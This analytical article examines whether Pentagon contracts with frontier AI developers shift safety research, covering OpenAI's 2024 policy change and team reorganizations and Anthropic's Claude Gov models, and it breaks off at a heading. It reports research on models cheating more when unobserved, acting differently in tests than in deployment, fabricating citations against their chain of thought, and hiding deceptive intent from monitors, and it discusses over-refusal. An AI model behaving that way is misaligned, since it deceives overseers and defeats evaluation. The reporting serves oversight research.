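# Defense contracts at frontier AI developers and their effect on safety research

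## Defense contracts, safety research and how one could change the other

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026), have supplied models to the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Until 2024, the industry had mostly barred or avoided military work. The developers also do AI safety research, and people disagree about how military work affects it. Some expect the department, as a demanding customer, to pay for better control over AI. Others expect it to shift effort toward models that perform well and rarely refuse requests. The contracts may also change almost nothing, because the developers may take their priorities from elsewhere.

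### The customer and its contracts

Frontier models are a small part of what the Pentagon buys. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts the defense budget for fiscal year 2026 at $1 trillion and estimates that AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion over several years. The model developers came to this market late. In July 2025, the department chose four of them at once, for contracts with a ceiling of $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A ceiling is the most that the government can pay, and the sum it has committed may be far lower. The four ceilings total $800 million, which is less than the $912 million in defense revenue that the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports for the drone maker Anduril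 in 2025 alone.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed these deals as prototype agreements, which are flexible contracts for developing and testing a prototype outside most ordinary procurement rules. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and found that the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on classified networks, which hold secret information and are separate from the public internet. Only people with security clearances can see what a model does there, which excludes outside researchers and probably most of a developer's own safety staff.

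The department also runs an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department is dropping Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" (any legal use, with no further limits from the company), then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that excludes a supplier's products from defense systems on national security grounds.

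### Three kinds of work under one name

"Safety" covers at least three things at these companies. Catastrophe-relevant safety research aims to prevent people from using AI to cause mass casualties, for example by getting its help with a biological weapon, and to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Mission reliability is how dependably a system performs the military task the Pentagon bought it for under realistic conditions. Obedience is how readily a model does what its authorized user asks, whatever the request. It is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines.

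Some critics would not call the first of these safety at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use "safety" in the older sense from systems engineering, which means keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. Engineers in that tradition start with a numerical limit on acceptable risk. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced such thresholds with talk of existential risk and an arms race, and that this makes it easier to put models to military uses that ordinary safety engineering would reject. Whether or not they are right, "safety" is ambiguous enough that a company can truthfully announce more safety work for the Pentagon when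 all of that work went into reducing wrong answers.

A model that summarizes intelligence reports for a military analyst could fail in different ways. It could cite a report that does not exist, which is a reliability failure, and the analyst may act on it. It could refuse to summarize an enemy commander's daily movements, a lawful request in wartime, which is a failure of obedience even if the model's facts are all correct. Or it could work through every report when the setting looks like a test, but in daily use skip a third of them and state that it covered them all. Nobody who relies on test results would know. This would be a small loss of control, and the same pattern in a model that runs cyber operations would be a large one.

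There is evidence for the last of these in current models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's newest model in an environment that tempts it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

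At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results considerably, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use, and a buyer who sees only those results cannot tell which.

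### Which fix helps with what

A program that checks every citation against the file would stop the invented source. It would also catch a deceptive model if the deception took the form of a bad citation, but it would miss the skipped reports.

Training the model to refuse less gets the analyst the summary of the commander's movements, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing a source. It could make invented sources more common, since the model should sometimes decline a question that the file cannot answer. It also makes misuse harder to prevent, because refusals are one of the main barriers to it. Obedience and control do overlap in one case, when a model stops because its operator orders it to. But a low refusal rate in tests is poor evidence that the model would stop in the field.

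Control research can improve reliability more easily than reliability research can improve control. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 sometimes fabricated facts and citations while its chain of thought contradicted what it told the user. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A monitor built to detect deception by reading that reasoning could also improve reliability by catching invented sources.

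Work on reliability contributes less to safety research, and CNAS explains why. A system that fails because it lacks ability improves as its ability grows, but a misaligned system, one that has learned an objective other than the intended one, may only get better at pursuing the wrong objective. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them. Tests can also miss misalignment if the wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior during testing, and a misaligned system may resist correction. The military has decades of experience with reliability failures. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace the fault because people had written the software line by line, but nobody can read a neural network that way.

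Reliability and loss-of-control risk have moved separately. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert assessment, reports that hallucinations have become less common, while some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts loss-of-control risk under its own heading, apart from its chapter on building reliable systems.

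### The case that military demand pays for alignment

Judd Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the objectives people intend) and stands to gain from government money for it. Rosenblatt (2025) made the optimistic case in February 2025 in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) made it more sharply that December in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*

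They argue that a military needs AI systems that keep their objective throughout a long autonomous mission, even in situations they weren't trained for and while an adversary tries to subvert them, and that shut down on command. Private labs optimize for commercial performance and leave these problems unsolved because they have little commercial importance. The government has paid before for fields that the market neglected, such as cryptography, and the Pentagon already demands the best equipment. On this reasoning, developers would do the research if Pentagon contracts demanded alignment too.

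They would then keep the results in their civilian products, because alignment tends to make models better. Rosenblatt's main example is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It began as an alignment technique and spread through the industry because it made models more useful. The favorite comparison is the F-16, a fighter whose designers accepted strict weight limits and got a better aircraft. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* relies on a similar idea, that a country cannot win an AI race with systems that do not loyally pursue its goals.

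RLHF is a poor example of military demand advancing alignment. Developers adopted it because commercial competition required it, as Rosenblatt says, and no defense customer had to ask for it. Rosenblatt also lists ten papers in which alignment methods improved performance. Most report gains in helpfulness, mathematical reasoning or factual accuracy, and none of them, as the essay summarizes them, deals with a model that behaves differently under observation. The papers make it plausible that a military buyer would pay for reliability, but they offer little evidence about control.

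The bigger difficulty is that the argument describes what contracts could do, not what they were doing in late 2025. Rosenblatt and Berg wrote that the country was "buying raw AI firepower without any comparable investment" in making the systems steerable and secure. They propose writing that investment into the contracts. Developers would have to spend computing resources on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), on shutdown procedures that a model cannot get around, and on removing sleeper agents (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off). Rosenblatt's earlier essay made a milder proposal, preferential contracting for firms that adopt the best alignment methods or openly test new ones. Neither proposal would be needed if the demand were already leading developers to do this work.

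CNAS makes a version of the argument that could still prove right. Until recently, the military's use of AI was limited by what the models could do. As models become able to plan operations or run cyber campaigns on their own, commanders will want to give them wider access, and lack of trust will become the limit. Demand for alignment would then rise with capability. The military might also need a harder kind of alignment than civilian customers do, since its models have to keep secrets and deceive an enemy when authorized, without hiding things from their own operators or deceiving them.

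### The case that buyers reward what they can see

The opposing claim starts from the purchasing office.

1. A buyer pays for what it measures. In the AI strategy that it issued on January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told the CDAO to track deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and made usage and mission impact the main basis for later funding decisions. It also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, as "a primary procurement criterion."
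2. Loss of control does not appear in those figures. A model that behaves well only in tests scores the same as one that behaves well everywhere, and perhaps higher if caution costs time.
3. Researchers and computing time are scarce, and the labs compete on visible measures of model quality. CNAS, which is friendly to military AI, concedes that even a lab that knows it underinvests in alignment will find it hard to divert people from that contest.
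4. A defense contract therefore adds one more reward for speed, performance and compliance. The control problems that no buyer can see remain without a sponsor, or lose staff to the work that has one.

The strategy is good evidence for the first step. It includes the sentence "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," and it lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove where they delay fielding. CNAS points out that the strategy never defines "alignment," and that the CDAO's own lexicon ties the word to whether a model's behavior and outputs represent human preferences or values, so the department may not have had loss of control in mind. Whatever it meant, the department is becoming less able to catch problems, even one as basic as an invented source. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees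 much of its operational testing.

CNAS adds that a buyer who cares about misalignment can still make it worse. If acquisition rules penalize a model whose chain of thought shows an intent to deceive, the developer has a reason to train the chain of thought until it no longer shows that intent, and the model may still be deceptive.

Steps three and four have much less evidence behind them. A strategy memo shows what a customer wants, but it is not evidence of how a developer's researchers spent their year. Contracts of this size may also be too small to change a large company's research in either direction. Congress has pushed against the memo's direction too. According to CNAS, the defense authorization act for 2026 requires the department to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. Safety research also has other sponsors.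 The UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project had reached £27 million in funding and would support 60 projects, with no procurement involved. Calling the research "unfunded" is therefore too strong. Someone could check whether it is "unfunded by these contracts" by looking at whether the buyer ordered control over the model and had any way to tell whether it got it.

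### Five channels, and what would count as evidence

Developers signed the contracts while their models were becoming far more capable, their companies were growing quickly, and a new administration was rewriting federal AI policy. Any of these changes could affect what a safety team works on, so a shift after a contract was signed is, by itself, weak evidence that the contract caused it. It helps to ask how the contract could have done so. The five likely routes are money, staff time, special model versions, access to secret information, and rules or penalties.

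Money is the most obvious way a defense contract could change safety research, and the easiest to misread. Pentagon revenue could pay for control research, but if the developer had already planned that work, the revenue only frees its own funds for something else. Convincing evidence would be a contract that lists such research as a deliverable and commits funds to it, or a project that stopped when the payments did. A growing safety budget is not enough, because everything at these companies has been growing; safety's share of the research budget is more informative than the amount. Defense money can also fund research outside the developers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supports university-led teams through *AI Forge* (2026), on the ground that commercial AI development leaves a gap where military missions have unusual requirements.

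Staff time may matter more than money, since few people can do safety research. If a cleared engineer spends a year fitting a model to a classified network, that year is not available for studying deception. Evidence of such a shift would be named researchers or whole teams moving from control problems to defense deployment without being replaced. Job advertisements and former employees' accounts can help establish this. Publication counts are hard to interpret, because a paper that appears three months after a contract probably began before it, and a researcher who stops publishing may have changed employer or may be doing the same work in secret.

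A developer can also build a separate version of its model for government users, or change the safety stack, the full set of safeguards around the model. These include safety training, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests or answers for a defined kind of harmful content. The Pentagon sought this kind of change when it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates," as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The best test would put the same requests to the government and public versions from the same date, and would cover behavior under observation as well as refusals. If only the refusals differ, the contract made the model more compliant without changing the other behavior tested. If the developer later carried the change over into its public model, the contract also affected users outside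 the Pentagon. A fall in refusals across every version suggests another cause, since ordinary customers dislike needless refusals too.

The optimists' case is strongest for classified information, which some safeguards depend on. For example, a developer that wants to screen questions about nuclear weapons cannot lawfully find out on its own which details are dangerous. If a safeguard runs on public models and its designers can say which part they could not have built from open sources, that is strong evidence that government access enabled catastrophe-relevant work. But the access may have come from a civilian agency, before any contract and without payment, so this is not yet evidence that defense contracts helped. Secrecy also hides results, so a lack of published findings means less here than it does for the other channels.

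Rules and penalties can affect companies without defense contracts as well as those with them. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman describes "regulation by contract", in which the Pentagon and its suppliers increasingly set the rules for military AI through procurement deals rather than through laws or regulations. The January strategy, for instance, required "any lawful use" language in every departmental contract for AI services within 180 days. Any effect would appear in a developer's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. The evidence would be clearest if a document or witness linked a change in that policy to the contract. If developers with no Pentagon business changed the same rules in the same months, politics or the market is the more likely cause. A company can also drop a limit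 on its customers and keep all its control researchers, so a changed rule counts as a changed research priority only if some project, test or team changed with it.

Anthropic's exit from defense work is the nearest thing to an experiment. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that the transition was about 90% complete. If defense work had been supporting a line of safety research at Anthropic, or crowding one out, the difference should appear in the months after the exit, with some delay for work already under way. The comparison is still flawed, because Anthropic is in court with its former customer and so has other reasons to change what it studies and publishes.

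## OpenAI's 2024 policy change and first military work

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned military use of its models outright. Its usage policy named "military and warfare" and the development of weapons among the physically dangerous activities that it prohibited. The new policy dropped the phrase "military and warfare" and told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others," with "develop or use weapons" as the example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that week that OpenAI had made the change without announcing it, as part of a larger rewrite.

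The old wording barred an army supply office from using ChatGPT to process purchase orders. The new wording apparently allowed this, but still prohibited using it to design a munition. It is unclear whether the office could process orders this way because OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix would not tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

### The stated reason and the critics' reading

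OpenAI first said it had changed the policy for clarity. Felix said the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has one sentence for that day, about making the rules "clearer" and adding "more service-specific guidance."

Within days, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave a second explanation at the World Economic Forum. She said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military," and that many people thought it ruled out uses the company supported, according to NBC San Diego. A spokesperson gave a cybersecurity example, telling Army Technology that OpenAI was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this work.

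This explanation is plausible, because OpenAI's partnership with a military research agency conflicted with its rule against military use. But an exemption for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved the conflict. OpenAI instead removed military use as a whole from its list of prohibited uses, which allowed much more than DARPA's project.

Critics focused on the latitude the new wording gave OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new text "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law," and pointed out that much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected OpenAI to support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined. Suchman thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it. Sarah Myers West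 of the AI Now Institute asked how OpenAI planned to enforce such vague language.

Enforcement had been doubtful under the old rule too. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes a WIRED investigation in which unnamed sources said the Pentagon was testing OpenAI's models through Microsoft as far back as 2023, while the ban was in force. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and resells its software. January 2024, when OpenAI stopped forbidding military use, is therefore a poor date for the start of that use. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data-analytics contractor Palantir began offering services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 to US defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to an October article in Fortune (2024) on OpenAI's own pitch to the military.

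OpenAI's policy, in force since November 20, 2026, still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use." It also prohibits national security uses that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. But the company can exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions," case by case and on written terms. All such customers must preserve human judgment over the use of force. Readers can no longer tell from the public rules what a given military customer may do, because much of that depends on the customer's agreement.

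### Drones and Cyber Command

OpenAI's first publicly announced partnership with a weapons maker was with Anduril, which builds drones, other weapons and a software platform called Lattice that connects them. The companies' press release of December 4, 2024, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes a project to help US and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time." OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, then pull together urgent information and reduce operators' workload.

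That is mission reliability work, because the customer wants the right answer about an approaching drone quickly. In the release, the companies also called a "shared commitment to AI safety and ethics" a cornerstone of the partnership and promised "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability." They named no research project, staff or budget to support these commitments. A protocol for using a drone-defense system responsibly may be worth having, but it would not help anyone detect a deceptive model.

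The deal's main limit was that it covered only defense against drones. Within hours, OpenAI employees doubted that the limit would hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* recounts that they asked on an internal forum, whose messages the Washington Post obtained, what would stop the military from using the technology against aircraft with people in them. They had some reason to ask, since the press release lists "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive and that democratic governments needed the technology because authoritarian ones would pursue it anyway. Some staff answered that the US also arms authoritarian allies.

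The anti-drone work is also in tension with OpenAI's assurances in January, when a spokesperson told CNBC that the policy did not allow customers to use its tools to "injure others or destroy property." Anti-drone systems often destroy the drone. OpenAI may have read an exception for defense into its rule, or it may have seen its role as informing the operator rather than firing. The second reading would be very close to what Suchman had predicted.

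In The Decoder's account, the employees were worried about what the models would be used for. None of the objections it reports is that the project would take people or computing power from safety research.

The other early contract is small and got almost no attention. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, hired OpenAI for $3.5 million of "AI platform training." The contract was active in March 2026, and Poulson calls it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. It was worth more than the $2 million the Pentagon had by then committed under OpenAI's better-known award, which has a $200 million ceiling. Poulson also notes that Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command, and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about the possible conflict of interest.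 "AI platform training" sounds like teaching personnel to use a product, and nothing in the phrase suggests research on controlling models.

The two sums total $5.5 million, less than 0.05% of the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI by January 2024. These known defense payments are too small to have financed a major safety program or to have given OpenAI a financial reason to close one. The true total is probably higher, because the main public spending database omits prototype agreements, and sales through Microsoft or another prime contractor may not appear under OpenAI's name. A company may also accept small contracts in the hope of winning large ones, in which case the revenue it expects matters more than what it has received so far.

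### The safety teams beside the defense dates

The claim that military work displaced safety work at OpenAI seems somewhat plausible at first, because the company repeatedly closed or reorganized safety teams in the same years it moved into defense.

| Date | Military work | Safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pentagon tests OpenAI models through Microsoft | OpenAI creates the Superalignment team and pledges 20% of its secured compute (July) |
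| January 2024 | OpenAI drops the ban on "military and warfare" | |
| May 2024 | | OpenAI disbands Superalignment |
| October 2024 | | OpenAI splits up the AGI Readiness team |
| December 2024 | Anduril partnership | |
| Mid-2025 | Award with a $200 million ceiling | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | News that OpenAI has disbanded the Mission Alignment team |
| By March 2026 | Classified deal; Cyber Command contract active | |
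| July 2026 | | Safety teams move under a research executive; disputed report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team |

Superalignment matters most here because its work was catastrophe-relevant in the strict sense. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes their plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power (compute) to have it work on controlling systems much smarter than people. They planned to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them.

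OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got near that amount. Its share of the quarterly budget was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said that nobody had ever defined the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI could also have argued that work elsewhere in the company counted, because it had pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected "many teams to contribute." It didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

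The dates are strong evidence against a military explanation for the team's compute shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, it started before OpenAI changed its military policy, and about a year or more before the Anduril deal. The known military activity in 2023 was the Pentagon's experiments through Microsoft and the start of the DARPA work, and neither seems likely to have used a noticeable part of the promised compute. When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, it reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members within the company, and Kahn does not report that any of them moved to defense projects.

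The AGI Readiness team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had earlier run OpenAI's policy research teams, which started the company's program of having outsiders probe its models for dangerous behavior. OpenAI divided the AGI Readiness staff among other teams about six weeks before it announced the Anduril partnership. The economists went to the new chief economist, and some projects went to the Mission Alignment team.

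The closest coincidence in time is between the disbanding of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and the company's agreement to join the military's portal. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news about the team in February 2026, around when Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* described the agreement. The seven-member team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is not alignment research despite the team's name. OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams.

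The changes of July 2026 are harder to judge. Safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate senior people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. They disagree about whether a team still exists around those leaders. OpenAI may have lost coordination more than research, since nobody appears to have lost a job, but neither side has given figures for staff or compute.

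By then OpenAI had far more military business than in 2024, so the timing no longer rules out an effect. But OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the change, calling it streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

### What the people who left gave as reasons

On resigning, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," in posts quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Leike also described a long disagreement with the leadership over "core priorities" and a struggle for compute. That phrase is broad enough to include the military policy, which had changed four months earlier, but Leike's specific complaints were about products and compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher who left around then, cited a gradual loss of trust in the leadership's ability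 to handle AGI responsibly. Sutskever left without publicly criticizing the company.

Brundage gave the most detailed explanation for leaving, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. The reasons were limits on publishing, a wish to be independent of the industry, and a sense of having already given OpenAI's executives most of the advice Brundage had to offer. Defense contracts are not among them. The essay comes closest to the subject under future research topics, where it argues that treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety. Six weeks later, OpenAI and Anduril justified their partnership by citing such a race with China. This suggests that defense work could weaken safety by making speed seem like a duty, even if no researchers were moved off safety work. Brundage did not say this had happened at OpenAI.

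Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 and cited the way the company had moved forward with its new Pentagon deal, as reported in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The resignation is evidence that defense work can lead senior staff to leave OpenAI, but safety research did not lose anyone as a result.

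The reasons people give publicly for leaving a company are imperfect evidence. In 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would fix it. The agreements might explain why some people kept quiet, but not why those who complained, openly or anonymously, would talk about products and computing power and leave out the military.

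### Product pressure as the rival explanation

Commercial pressure fits the 2024 evidence much better. According to Fortune's (2024) coverage of Brundage's departure, OpenAI gave staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, and about half of its safety-focused employees left in the few months leading up to August 2024. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. OpenAI had almost no military revenue at the time.

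Product pressure is only part of the explanation. Bob McGrew, the executive who relayed the refusals of compute, ran research, and Kahn's sources did not say how OpenAI used the chips instead. They may have gone to training the next model rather than serving customers. Internal politics probably mattered too. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, which left the Superalignment team without the one member who had the standing to win arguments over compute. There was also a real disagreement about method. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach that put much more weight on testing models already in development than on theories for controlling future ones. OpenAI did not need a military buyer to move toward problems it could measure in its current products, the shift that critics expect such a buyer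 to cause.

The military work and the weaker safety teams may both result from a desire for revenue and growth. A company that badly wants both will sell to more kinds of customers, including the Pentagon, and will be slow to give up a fifth of its compute to research that no customer has asked for. If that is what happened at OpenAI, canceling the Anduril and Cyber Command contracts would not have brought Superalignment back.

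## Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and the Claude Gov models

Anthropic is a better case than OpenAI for studying whether defense work affects safety research. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and the US military came to use its models heavily. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its Claude models were reportedly the department's most widely used frontier AI and the only such models on its classified systems.

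### Who ran the system

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform. The platform ran on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that could hold information classified up to secret, one level below top secret. The press release, which appears in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), covers the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The partners expected Claude to process large amounts of complex data, spot trends, speed up document review and help officials make decisions under time pressure.

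The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, as Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune. The department's contract was with a prime contractor, and the companies whose platforms included Claude agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic had no direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office until July 2025.

The most detailed public account of this process is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued that August in Anthropic's lawsuit. Anthropic handed over a finished model. The department and the cloud companies then tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responded to feedback and requests but neither ran nor supervised the tests.

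Once the model was in use, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, change the model's behavior or shut it down. A deployed model stays fixed, so Anthropic had to train a replacement to change it, and the department decided whether to install it. In April 2026, Anthropic told an appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and could not see what happened after deployment, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

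The court based much of this on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy had an obvious interest in showing that Anthropic could not sabotage a military system, but the government, which had an equally strong interest in showing the opposite, offered no evidence against the account.

The usage policy was therefore an agreement between companies. If an officer had used Claude for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic could not have stopped the use by technical means and probably would not have found out unless someone reported it.

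### What the exceptions allowed

In mid-2024, before the Palantir deal, Anthropic announced "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, "the design or use of weapons," censorship and malicious cyber operations.

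The military exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's rating for models that it thinks do not yet need its stronger protections against catastrophic misuse. This was the only condition that tied the exceptions to catastrophic risk, and it would have excluded Anthropic's most dangerous models.

The help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still had the same condition in December 2025, and it named domestic surveillance among the prohibited uses. It also listed what Anthropic considers before granting an exception:

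- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- the agency's willingness to keep talking with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has

These are sensible criteria for choosing a customer. Most of them, though, are things Anthropic could judge before a deployment and not during one.

By January 2026, the rules for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted much more than the 2024 announcement had described. The district court found that they allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, as well as foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic may not regard an authorized military cyberattack as "malicious," but few readers of the public help page would have guessed that the company permitted any. The public rules, like OpenAI's current policy, were a poor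 guide to what the military could do.

The Pentagon's version always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits led to Anthropic's break with the department in 2026.

Anthropic wrote the exceptions for defense customers, so the changes are good evidence that those customers affected its rules, but not that its research changed.

### A model that refuses less

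The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic made them public three months later in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only people working in classified environments could use them. The announcement named four improvements:

1. They "refuse less when engaging with classified information."
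2. They understand intelligence and defense documents better.
3. They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
4. They interpret complex cybersecurity data better.

The first is obedience, and the rest are mission reliability or capability. None of them makes it easier to detect or control a deceptive model.

Anthropic had a good reason to reduce refusals. A model trained for the public may treat a classified document as a leak and decline to discuss it, which makes it useless to an analyst who has to read such documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to let the agency do its job. But Anthropic says in its complaint that the Claude Gov models are also less likely to refuse requests about military operations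 and threat analysis that it would prohibit for civilians.

Anthropic said Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models." The announcement gave no results, so readers can't tell whether Claude Gov did as well as the public models. For example, they can't tell whether training Claude to accept more requests about enemy weapons also made it more willing to help with biological weapons.

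Claude Gov underwent the same testing as Anthropic's commercial models but did not have the same safeguards. The commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The California court found that Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

How much weaker safeguards matter depends on the risk. Claude Gov's users have security clearances and work on closed networks, so a terrorist is much less likely to gain access to it than to the public version, and weaker filters may be acceptable. Vetting users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own, so monitoring the model matters as much on a classified network as anywhere else, and perhaps more if the model is helping to run cyber operations.

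The Pentagon's own tests fill only part of this gap. Prompts that imitate real tasks work well for checking whether a model reads a document correctly, but they are less reliable if the model can recognize a test and behave better during it.

### Claude in the Iran war

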